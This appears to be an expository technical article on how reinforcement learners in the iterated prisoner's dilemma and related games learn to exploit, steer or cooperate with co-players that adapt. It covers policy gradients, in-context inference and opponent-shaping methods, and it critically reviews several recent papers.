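# How Reinforcement Learners Learn to Exploit, and to Cooperate with, Co-players That Adapt

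## The game, the agents and the two speeds of learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its future reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Their interests may be opposed, as in chess, or identical, as when two robots carry a table together. Most dealings between people, firms or programs fall in between, and a self-interested learner then has to find out how much helping the others serves its own interests.

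The other agent in such a game is called the co-player, whether it is a friend or a rival. A co-player may follow a fixed rule, or it may adapt, changing its play during the game in response to what it sees. The learner can steer an adaptive co-player, because a move made now affects how the co-player behaves later. Training that rewards only the learner's own gains may therefore produce an agent that exploits adaptive co-players. When each agent can steer the other, the same kind of training can lead to cooperation, or to a collapse in which both lose. Much of the work on these questions uses one small game.

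### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

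A player who cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting therefore earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the co-player does. In a single round, a self-interested player defects, so two such players each get 0, when they could each have had 1 by cooperating.

In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly and see what happened in earlier rounds, so defecting now may lower a player's payoff later. Theorists usually also require that steady cooperation yield a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting one another. That condition holds here, since two players who alternate average only half a point a round.

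If both players know that round 100 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in round 99 then can't secure cooperation in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperative equilibria therefore need a game that goes on forever or stops at random. Weis and colleagues nevertheless use 100 rounds, arguing that this is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A learner that can keep accurate count of the rounds might not behave that way.

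### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A memory-one policy looks only at the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the round before. An agent with five such numbers, fixed in advance, is a tabular agent. Four famous policies use only zeros and ones:

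| Policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), who built agents to extend the idea to more complex games, call it nice because it begins by cooperating, provokable because it tries to avoid exploitation, and forgiving. Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round.

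A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against a given co-player policy. Suppose the co-player plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds. An agent that always cooperates earns 100 points, one that always defects earns 2, all in the first round, and one that alternates earns 50. The best response is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 101. The extra point is another instance of the end effect. Against a co-player whose actions don't depend on the agent's, the best response is to defect in every round, no matter how often the co-player cooperates.

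Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because a lone cooperator would lose 1 a round. In the endless game, two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium if they care enough about the future. How much they care is usually expressed as a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. With the payoffs above, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when the discount factor is at least one half. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) recall in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that, by the folk theorems, most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, and an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad for everyone in it.

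### Learning by policy gradient

A policy gradient method treats the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ: five numbers for a memory-one policy, many thousands of weights for a neural network. The agent plays a batch of episodes, an episode being one complete play of the game. The algorithm then moves θ a small step in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,(R_t-b_t)\right]$$

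Here J is the agent's expected total reward, and πθ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took in round t, after the history hₜ. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which to change θ to make this action more likely. Rₜ is the return, the sum of the rewards from round t to the end of the episode (discounting left out), and bₜ is a baseline, roughly the return that the agent normally gets from that point on. The update makes the action more likely if the return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. More elaborate versions mostly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate.

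The formula has no term for a change in the co-player's policy. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent trained this way a naive learner. It updates its weights to raise its own reward as though the co-player's policy were fixed.

### What goes wrong beside other learners

A learner's environment changes, however, when its co-player is also learning. The learner judges an action by past returns, which depended on how the co-player was playing at the time, so its estimates go out of date as the co-player changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) isolated the problem using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward to come for each action in each situation. All their Q-learners learned to play optimally against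 tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another Q-learner. Those with longer histories, longer exploration and lookup tables instead of recurrent networks did best.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that the agent also influences how its environment changes, because the co-player learns from the agent's actions. These changes make learning harder, but the agent's influence over them gives it an opportunity to steer them to its advantage.

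Even if all the agents' learning converges, it may converge to a poor equilibrium. This problem, called equilibrium selection, can arise without any conflict of interest. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied games in which both agents always receive the same reward. In one game, each agent has three actions. Two of the matching pairs pay 10 and a safe middle pair pays 2, but mixing up the two good pairs brings a penalty. When the penalty is 100, early random exploration gives the good actions very low estimated values. Both agents then settle on the safe pair and stay there, because the safe action is best for each as long as the other plays it. The chance of reaching a good equilibrium rises as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

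### Why small learners tend to defect

In the prisoner's dilemma the two difficulties combine. Cooperating reduces the agent's reward by 1 now. The agent can make up that loss only if cooperating makes the co-player more likely to cooperate in the next round, where the co-player's cooperation is worth 2. Ignoring discounting and effects beyond the next round, the agent therefore gains only if its cooperation raises the probability that the co-player cooperates by more than 0.5. The increase is 1 against tit-for-tat, but about 0 against a newly initialised learner, which acts more or less at random whatever has happened. When two new learners meet, each therefore gets more reward by defecting and learns to defect more often. Their updates don't favour becoming more like tit-for-tat, because the benefit of reciprocity would come from a change in the co-player, and a naive learner treats the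 co-player as fixed.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners using the table's payoffs minus 2, so mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, the learners ended with an average of −1.98 a round, which is 0.02 on the table's scale, where mutual cooperation gives 1. The average was the same whether the learners had exact gradients or estimated them from play. These agents were memory-one policies of five probabilities each, with no neural network, but Foerster and colleagues also trained recurrent networks in the Coin Game. In this small grid world, an agent earns a point for any coin it picks up, and the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was of its own colour. The naive networks picked up coins of both colours indiscriminately, which amounts to defection. LOLA, the method Foerster and colleagues developed, adds the co-player's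 anticipated learning step to the update.

Weis and colleagues give the clearest example with networks in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They trained recurrent networks only against one another, using either a standard policy gradient method or their own. Across ten random seeds, the networks ended up in mutual defection under both methods.

The older literature supports this point less strongly than later citations suggest. Several later papers, including that of Weis and colleagues, cite Claus and Boutilier for the tendency to mutual defection, but Claus and Boutilier studied common-interest games, in which no player has a reason to defect. Their work supports only the claim about poor equilibria. Sandholm and Crites did use the prisoner's dilemma, and Foerster and colleagues call their own policy gradient result consistent with that study, but its summary reports difficulty, which is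 a weaker finding than regular defection.

Independent learners do not always defect. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner with a memory of one round, playing against a copy of itself, can move from always defecting to Pavlov if its initial value estimates are too high. While both copies defect, they update only the estimate for defecting after mutual defection, which falls towards its true, low value. The estimate for cooperating stays the same, so it eventually becomes the higher of the two and the agents try cooperating. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation then overtakes the one for defecting in a similar way, so the agents keep cooperating and their strategy stops changing. This happens with high probability when the learning rate is small and the agents explore little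 at random. When they explored in 20% of their moves, cooperation disappeared. A small neural network, first trained for 500 steps against a random player, also moved from defection to Pavlov.

The proof requires Pavlov to be an equilibrium, so the discount factor must exceed the temptation to defect divided by the gain from cooperating together. With the payoffs in the table, this ratio is (2 − 1) / (1 − 0) = 1, so the proof does not apply for any discount factor below 1. A player who defects once against Pavlov earns 2 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, while a player who keeps cooperating earns 1 in each of those rounds. The totals are equal, so any discounting favours defection. Bertrand and colleagues used payoffs that make cooperation more attractive. They name self-play as their main limitation, though they cite simulations in which separate Q-learners still cooperate most of the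 time. Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a compatible conclusion for a wide class of Q-learning methods, that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the players end in cooperation or defection. Mutual defection is therefore best seen as what small policy gradient learners do in this game from ordinary starting points. An experimenter who changes the algorithm, the payoffs or the initial values should rerun the baseline before assuming mutual defection.

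### Two speeds of learning

So far, learning has meant changing the agent's parameters between episodes. This is in-weight learning, and it is slow. Weis and colleagues updated their policy gradient agents on batches of thousands of episodes, and the agents in their main experiment had still not converged after 70,000 training iterations.

A network with memory can also learn within a single episode without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it takes only a few rounds. The networks of Weis and colleagues carry a list of 128 numbers from round to round, update it after each observation, and use it to choose the next action. The weights determine how the list changes, and the list stores what the network has learned about its current co-player. The list resets at the end of the episode.

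Suppose a network meets two kinds of co-player, one that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat. The two behave identically as long as the network cooperates. If the network defects in round 2 and cooperates in round 3, the co-player's move in round 3 shows which kind it is. Against tit-for-tat, the network loses only one point over the episode by running this test. Against the unconditional cooperator, it can defect for the remaining 97 rounds and finish with 198 points instead of 100. The test therefore raises the network's average score if more than about one in a hundred co-players always cooperates. In-weight learning over many episodes can find this procedure and store it in the weights, and in-context learning then carries it out against each new co-player.

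In-context learning is different from simply reacting to a co-player's moves. Tit-for-tat reacts to every move, but it responds to a given outcome the same way in round 80 as in round 2. An agent that learns in context may respond differently in round 80 because of what it has seen in the rounds between.

Earlier work assigned fast and slow learning to separate agents. In Meulemans and colleagues' set-up, the fast learner is a naive agent that sees only the current episode and updates its weights after every batch of episodes. The slow learner is a learning-aware agent that sees a history spanning many episodes, so it can observe how the naive agent changes, and it updates its weights much less often.

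Weis and colleagues noticed that one network can be both the naive learner and the learning-aware one. Within an episode, it adapts to its co-player as a naive learner would, only faster. Across episodes, its weights change in ways that reflect how co-players adapted to it, which makes it learning-aware on the slower timescale. When two such networks play each other, each can steer the other's fast adaptation and may slowly learn how to do so, perhaps by extortion, in which the co-player does best by cooperating while the extortioner keeps the larger share.

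## Building a co-player that adapts within an episode

An experimenter studying how a learner steers an adaptive co-player must first choose how the co-player adapts. It can take gradient steps between episodes or update explicit beliefs by a known rule. It can also be a sequence model, a network that infers the learner's strategy from the history of the episode and responds accordingly. This choice determines the resources the experiment requires and the questions it can answer.

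### Gradient steps, beliefs or a sequence model

A co-player that takes gradient steps is a naive learner. Because the experimenter chose the update rule, they can calculate how the learner's play will change the co-player. This design therefore suits questions about steering an actual training process. But the learner has to follow the co-player over many episodes, and the results hold only for that update rule.

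Adaptation by gradient steps is also slow. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which players cook soup together, by fine-tuning a trained agent during 50 games with each unfamiliar partner. The agent scored an average of 56.3 per game, compared with 56.2 without fine-tuning. In one test, taking larger steps, at the highest learning rate reported, lowered the average from about 29 to 22. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which deals with repeated negotiation, rejects repeated fine-tuning because it needs too much data, and instead has a language model imitate the opponent from the record of past games.

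A co-player can also keep explicit beliefs about the learner. Suppose it takes the learner for a tabular agent and at the start considers every value of each cooperation probability equally likely. If a certain outcome has occurred n times, and the learner cooperated c times in the round that followed, Bayes' rule gives this estimate of the probability that the learner will cooperate the next time:

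$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

After seeing four cooperations out of four, the co-player estimates the probability of cooperation as 5/6. It then works out a best response to its estimates. *StratFormer* (2026) traces this approach in poker to Southey and colleagues, who used Dirichlet priors, which extend the same rule to more than two actions. Other systems keep a library of strategies and score each one by how well it explains the partner's recent actions, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes.

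When the co-player's beliefs are explicit, the experimenter can read them after every round and calculate how any move by the learner, including a misleading one, would shift them. But the co-player can consider only the possibilities that the designer wrote down. A learner that changes its strategy halfway through is not a tabular agent, and the rule above will average its old and new behaviour. Finding the best response to each new belief also takes a lot of computation in larger games.

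A sequence model uses the same weights to infer how the other player behaves and to respond. It can adapt within a few rounds without a hand-written learning rule, so it suits experiments on whether steering and cooperation can arise without one. But it needs a lot of training, and afterwards the experimenter doesn't know what rule the network has learned, or whether it has learned to adapt at all.

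### The recipe of Weis and colleagues

Weis and colleagues trained a sequence model against tabular agents in their 100-round game, drawing each agent's five cooperation probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. The model receives no label for its co-player, so it can only infer what kind of agent it faces from the play. It observes the outcome of every round, with its own action listed first, and its memory lets it use all earlier rounds of the episode.

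To study adaptation by itself, they trained the network only against tabular agents and then froze its weights. The resulting co-player adapts within an episode but starts every new episode the same. In their full experiment, each learner played half its games against tabular agents and half against another learner. Both the variety of co-players and the lack of labels mattered, since learners without tabular co-players, or with labels, ended in mutual defection.

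They used two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard policy gradient method in which the network has a second output, the critic. The critic estimates V(x), the return to expect from history x onwards, and so supplies the baseline in the policy gradient. After each round the algorithm computes the advantage:

$$A(x_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)$$

Here r is the reward for the round and γ is the discount factor, which Weis and colleagues set to 0.99. The advantage replaces the return minus the baseline. In practice, they blend advantages computed over longer stretches of play and add a small bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy from settling too early. A2C does not directly train the network to model its co-player, so the network learns to do so only if the information in its memory leads to higher rewards.

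Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), their own method, starts from prediction. It trains the network p on records of whole games to predict the next observation (which contains the co-player's move), the agent's own next action and the reward. The network can then simulate the game, and it also describes how the agent tends to play. The agent chooses its actions from this policy:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat{Q}(x,a)\big)$$

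The prior p(a | x) is the network's probability that the agent takes action a after history x. Q̂ estimates the return from that action. To compute it, the agent simulates taking the action, uses the network to sample both players' moves over the next 15 rounds, and adds up the predicted rewards. The constant β sets how strongly these estimates reweight the prior.

The formula gives the policy π that maximises the agent's expected Q at a given history, minus a penalty of 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p, which measures how far the new policy departs from the prior. At the maximum, Q(a) − (1/β) log(π(a)/p(a)) is the same for every action, and solving for π gives the formula. The penalty is there because the simulation assumes that the agent will keep playing as p predicts, and this assumption becomes less accurate as π moves away from p. Weis and colleagues prove that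 their simplified objective matches the true one to first order around p, and they keep β at 0.01. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, an action that earns 10 points more than the other over the simulated rounds then rises in probability only from 50% to about 52.5%.

PPI therefore needs many small improvements. Weis and colleagues first pretrain the network on 200,000 games between random tabular agents, then run 30 phases of improvement. At the start of each phase, they retrain the network from random weights on all the games recorded so far. Its new prior contains the earlier improvements, and the formula tilts it further. The agent then plays 20,000 games with the tilted policy and adds them to the record, which grows to 800,000 games by the end of the last phase.

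Pretraining already pushes the network towards belief updating. When co-players' probabilities are drawn uniformly, the best possible prediction of the next move is (c + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula the belief-based co-player uses. An experimenter can compare the pretrained network's predictions with this value to see how much of the inference the network has learned.

### Why variety forces inference

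Once an agent knows a tabular agent's five numbers, and leaving aside the end of the game, it needs to look only at the last outcome to choose well. Some rule that assigns one action to each of the four possible outcomes is then a best response. There are 16 such rules, and which of them is best depends on the co-player. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are:

| Co-player | Best response | Always defect | Always cooperate |
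|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither constant reply is best against all five, and no memory-one policy can be best even against the first three. To earn the full 2 a round from an unconditional cooperator, a policy must keep defecting once it has defected against a cooperating player. To avoid losses to an unconditional defector, it must keep defecting after mutual defection. If a policy does both, its first defection against tit-for-tat locks both players into defection for the rest of the game. If it never defects first, it gets only 1 a round from the unconditional cooperator. An agent therefore has to remember more than the last round to do best against all three.

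Variety has this effect only if the best action depends on the co-player. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks in Overcooked with partners who were fast at some tasks and slow at others, and let some of the networks tell their partner which of two tasks to do. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probes did best on agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign tasks. Agents that trained with the same variety but couldn't assign tasks held less information about the partner in memory than agents trained with a single partner.

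### Checking that the agent adapts

Weis and colleagues tested their frozen network by plotting its payoff, round by round, against fixed strategies. The network quickly moved to the best response to each opponent within the episode, and networks trained with A2C did the same. They call this Step 1 because their later experiments exploit this adaptation.

Such a plot needs the best-response payoff as a reference line and carefully chosen opponents. Pavlov is useless here because constant defection, constant cooperation and the best response all earn 1 a round against it. Grim trigger is misleading because an agent that defects once to find out whom it is facing will earn almost nothing from then on, even if it identifies its opponent correctly.

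A rising curve can also come from a rule that never changes. For example, an agent might defect in round 1 and after any round in which it defected and its co-player cooperated, and cooperate otherwise. It earns 2 a round from an unconditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat it earns 2, 0, −1 and then 1 in every further round, which is the best long-run payoff, as if it had learned something. Against an unconditional defector it loses 1 in every round after the first. The test therefore has to include all three co-players.

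Hiding the history is a more direct test, because it shows how much of the payoff depends on what the agent remembers. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) did this in two small poker games. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and Leduc poker has six cards, a shared card and two rounds. The agent plays sessions of 100 hands against one opponent. One part of its network processes the current hand, and a transformer summarises each earlier hand, then combines the summaries. Murgoci and colleagues trained the agent against past versions of itself and a set of hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. They then evaluated the same weights with and without access to the earlier hands, against both the weak players from training and new ones.

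The table gives average winnings per hand over eight training runs, in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last two columns show what a player following a Nash equilibrium would win from the same opponents, and what a player who knew each opponent's strategy in advance could win, averaged over the opponents.

| Opponents | Full history | History hidden | Nash play | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
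| Kuhn, from training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Without the history, the agent lost about half its winnings in Leduc and at least 70% in Kuhn. Murgoci and colleagues say the loss was larger in Kuhn because a single hand reveals so little about the opponent that an agent without memory has almost no information to use.

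They call the gap a lower bound on what the history contributes, but that seems too strong. Part of their case is that the agent without history still beats Nash play in Leduc against both sets of opponents, but against the new ones it won 0.52 and Nash play won 0.53. Hiding the history late in a session also puts the network in a situation it rarely met in training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. Their other comparison avoids this problem by using agents trained from the start without the history transformer. The full agent exploited every comparable opponent more thoroughly than those agents did.

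In the prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter could hide the history by resetting the network's memory before each round and showing it only the last outcome. A cleaner variant would replace the memory with one from a game that had the same last outcome but a different co-player. The network would then receive familiar input, and any change in its next move would have to come from the earlier rounds.

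Changing the co-player in the middle of an episode tests whether the agent keeps adapting. Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step episode with one whose strengths were reversed. The agent reassigned the tasks, and soup production recovered. However, they had trained it on episodes in which the partner changed half the time. An agent trained with only one co-player per episode has no incentive to detect a change, so it may well fail this test even if it adapts well at the start.

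### The purely cooperative case

When players share a reward, neither can gain by exploiting the other, so experimenters can study adaptation without the complications of extortion or defection. Wang and colleagues trained their Coordination Transformer, CooT, in a shared-reward version of the game Overcooked. They first made 36 pairs of agents. In most pairs, one agent had a hidden preference, such as avoiding dishes, and the other had learned a best response to it. CooT takes five games played by such a pair as input and learns to predict what the best-responding agent would do in a given situation. It learns by imitating agents that have already adapted to their partners, whereas the networks of Weis and colleagues had to discover good replies from rewards or simulated returns.

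CooT starts with an empty record for each new partner and adds each finished game, keeping the latest five. It adapts in context, but mainly across episodes. Over five kitchens, it averaged 68.8 per game, compared with 56.2 for a recurrent agent trained by reinforcement learning with a varied population of partners. The advantage depended on the kitchen. CooT did no better in a ring-shaped kitchen (38.3 versus 41.1), but it scored higher (46.0 versus 29.4) when the same kitchen offered several recipes, which gave the players more to agree on.

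Wang and colleagues also switched CooT's partner. CooT needed one to six games, 3.67 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. After five games, the record no longer includes the old partner, so the slowest recoveries may reflect forgetting more than inference. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the average score rose from 33.9 with one remembered game to 41.1 with five, then fell to 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated games, but it is not much larger than the spread between training runs in their main experiment.

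In a study with 36 human players, half named CooT the best of four partners. But the players rated its adaptivity at 3.1, close to the 2.9 they gave an agent trained with a diverse population, so their impressions are a poor substitute for the tests above.

### When adaptation fails to appear

If the pool of co-players is too narrow, the agent learns replies that suit the co-players it trained with and does worse against others. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of training partners from 36 to 12, CooT's score in the ring-shaped kitchen fell from 38.3 to 29.1.

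Raw scores can hide this failure, because new opponents may be easier to exploit. In Leduc poker, Murgoci and colleagues' agent won slightly more from new opponents than from familiar ones, and they conclude that it exploits both equally well. But it won 72% of the best-response payoff against familiar opponents and only 60% against new ones. In Kuhn poker, the share fell from over 90% to about half. The experimenter should therefore hold some co-players back from training and measure the agent's score against each one as a share of the best-response payoff.

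An agent may also learn one average response to all co-players and never adapt it. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* warns that training one agent against a whole population tends to produce "a static generalist policy". Such an agent treats different co-players alike in the same situation, even late in the episode, and performs almost as well when its history is hidden from it.

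In the prisoner's dilemma this failure is easy to miss, because a constant reply does well against uniformly drawn tabular agents. If the agent always defects, the co-player still cooperates half the time on average, because the uniform distribution favors neither action. The agent then earns an average of 1 a round, as much as each player earns when both cooperate. In a long game, constant cooperation beats constant defection against only about 7% of these co-players. A high average score against the pool is therefore not evidence that the agent adapts, but a test against tit-for-tat will expose an agent that always defects.

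## How a co-player's adaptation enters the learning signal

The frozen network from the previous section is part of the environment for an agent that trains against it. An ordinary policy gradient can then capture the agent's influence on the co-player without a model of how the co-player learns, as long as the co-player reacts before the agent stops counting rewards.

### The reaction is part of the return

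The probability of a whole episode is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the co-player's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\text{episode})=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t\log q(b_t\mid h_t)$$

Here q is the co-player's policy and bₜ is its action in round t. Only the first sum depends on θ, so the second disappears when we differentiate with respect to θ, and the policy gradient formula contains no probabilities for the co-player's actions. The co-player's behaviour enters through the return Rₜ, also called the reward-to-go. The co-player chooses its action in round t + 1 after seeing a history that contains aₜ, so every later reward may depend on aₜ.

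With the payoffs used here, an agent's reward in any round is 2 if the co-player cooperates, minus 1 if the agent itself cooperates. Cooperating in round t instead of defecting therefore changes the expected return by

$$\Delta_t=-1+\sum_{s>t}\left(2\,\Delta q_s-\Delta p_s\right)$$

where Δqₛ is the resulting change in the probability that the co-player cooperates in round s, and Δpₛ is the change in the agent's own probability. Against a newly initialised learner, Δqₛ is about 0, so defecting pays. Against a co-player that does react, the same formula can favour cooperation.

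### A co-player that flips coins first

Suppose the co-player flips a coin in each of the first 10 rounds to decide whether to cooperate. It watches how the agent responds, and then plays its best response for the remaining 90 rounds. Compare two fixed policies for the agent:

| Co-player | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Flips coins for all 100 rounds | 100 | 49.5 |
| Flips coins for 10 rounds, then plays its best response | 10 | 95 |

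Against a co-player that chooses each move by coin flip, an agent that always defects averages 1 per round. Tit-for-tat averages 0 in the first round, when it always cooperates, and 0.5 in each later round, when it cooperates half the time. If the co-player never stops flipping coins, always defecting earns twice as much in the long run.

If the co-player adapts after round 10, it defects against the constant defector, who earns nothing from then on. It cooperates with tit-for-tat, which has earned 4.5 points by then. Tit-for-tat gets an average of 1.5 points in round 11, because it may still be retaliating for a defection in round 10, and 1 point in each of the remaining 89 rounds. Its total is 95, or 93 if the co-player defects in the last round.

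The reversal depends on how soon the co-player adapts. If it chooses by coin flip for the first n of the 100 rounds, the constant defector earns n and tit-for-tat earns about 100 − n/2, so tit-for-tat earns more only if the co-player adapts before about round 67. The learner only has to play whole episodes with each kind of behaviour and compare the total rewards. Weis and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary learner can use this signal. They trained a new agent only against their frozen network, and it learned to extort the network.

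### The direct term and the shaping term

Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, separate the two effects in a general theorem. They give the co-player an internal state η, which could be its network weights, its memory or its beliefs. The state changes by a rule U:

$$\eta_{t+1}=U(\eta_t,\theta,\xi_t)$$

where θ are the agent's parameters and ξₜ is whatever the co-player observes, including the agent's action. If the agent's objective J depends on both θ and η, the chain rule gives

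$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_\theta\eta_t)^\top\,\nabla_{\eta_t}J}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

The direct term is what the agent gains by changing its play while the co-player's state stays the same. The shaping term multiplies the agent's effect on that state by what the state is worth to the agent. The effect builds up over time:

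$$\nabla_\theta\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\partial U}{\partial\eta_t}\nabla_\theta\eta_t+\frac{\partial U}{\partial\theta}$$

For example, suppose the agent cooperates with probability p in every round. The co-player cooperates with probability η, which moves a tenth of the way towards p after each round. The agent's expected reward in a round is 2η − p, so the direct term is −1. A small increase in p raises η by 0.1 times that increase after one round, by 0.19 times after two, and eventually by nearly the full amount. The shaping term is therefore 0.2 in round 2, exceeds 1 from round 8 onwards, and approaches 2. Over 100 rounds, the direct terms add up to −100 and the shaping terms to about 180, so cooperating more increases the agent's total reward. An agent that looked only a few rounds ahead would conclude that cooperating more reduces it.

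The theorem's recursion holds the observations ξₜ fixed. In most games the agent influences the co-player through its actions, which change those observations. A policy gradient accounts for this influence by sampling actions and comparing the returns that follow. A method that only differentiates U with the actions held fixed misses this influence and needs an ordinary policy gradient to account for it.

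### Shaping what others believe

Sane and colleagues apply the theorem to hidden-role games, where players try to work out who is on which side. Their method, D-BOS, takes η to be an observer's belief b about the agent's role. The belief follows Bayes' rule, which they write as

$$b_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t+\log b_t)$$

Here ℓₜ lists, for each possible role, the log-probability that an agent in that role would have taken the observed action. The softmax function turns the sums back into probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and sees it take an action that spies take 60% of the time and loyal players 20%. The observer's belief that the agent is a spy rises from 50% to 75%. If spies also took that action 20% of the time, the belief would stay at 50%.

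D-BOS computes observers' beliefs k steps ahead and uses a trained critic to estimate their value to the agent. It then adjusts the policy so that the actions already played would have led to more valuable beliefs. This correction is added to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The correction assumes that observers judge the agent by its current policy. It can be used even if observers don't follow Bayes' rule, but the beliefs the agent shapes then exist only in its own model.

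The experiments compare D-BOS with plain PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which rewards the agent at every step for hiding its role. In Rescue-the-General, the agent hunts a general whom a team of four is trying to rescue. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In a Coin Game with one agent and three observers, the agent's role determines whether it is penalized for taking the others' coins. The table gives the mean and standard error for the shaping agent.

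| Method | Rescue-the-General, win rate | Avalon, win rate | Coin Game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
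| D-BOS, 1 step, observers' views predicted | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – |
| D-BOS, 3 steps, observers' views predicted | – | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |

Only the last two rows show a clear advantage over PPO. In those runs the agent predicted what each observer could see, whereas in the others it used its own view for every observer. In Avalon, the gain from 0.343 to 0.423 is smaller than the standard error of the second figure, and the best result of all came from looking only one step ahead. These results therefore don't prove the need to plan beliefs several steps ahead, although Sane and colleagues say they do. The apparent doubling of the win rate in Rescue-the-General is as uncertain as the Avalon gain.

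PPO is also a stronger baseline than readers might expect from its "no shaping" label, because its returns already include the observers' responses to the agent. The comparison therefore measures only what an explicit model of the observers' beliefs adds. Sane and colleagues left out other shaping methods because of the computation required. They also trained the observers alongside the agent, so it is unclear whether the learned behaviour would work on unfamiliar players.

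Sane and colleagues' error analysis is useful beyond these games. If the agent misjudges the log-probabilities by at most ε at each step, its estimate of the observer's belief can be off by up to 2kε after k steps. The bound on the gradient error grows faster because it includes a term proportional to k². Looking further ahead therefore captures more of the co-player's reaction but relies more heavily on the agent's model of the co-player. Sane and colleagues attribute the poor five-step result in Rescue-the-General to this accumulation of error.

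### What hides the signal

The signal disappears if the co-player adapts only after the episode ends. If the co-player plays all 100 rounds with the same reactions and then updates its weights, the update doesn't affect that episode's return. The agent may meet the changed co-player in the next episode, but the formula doesn't credit the agent's earlier actions for the change.

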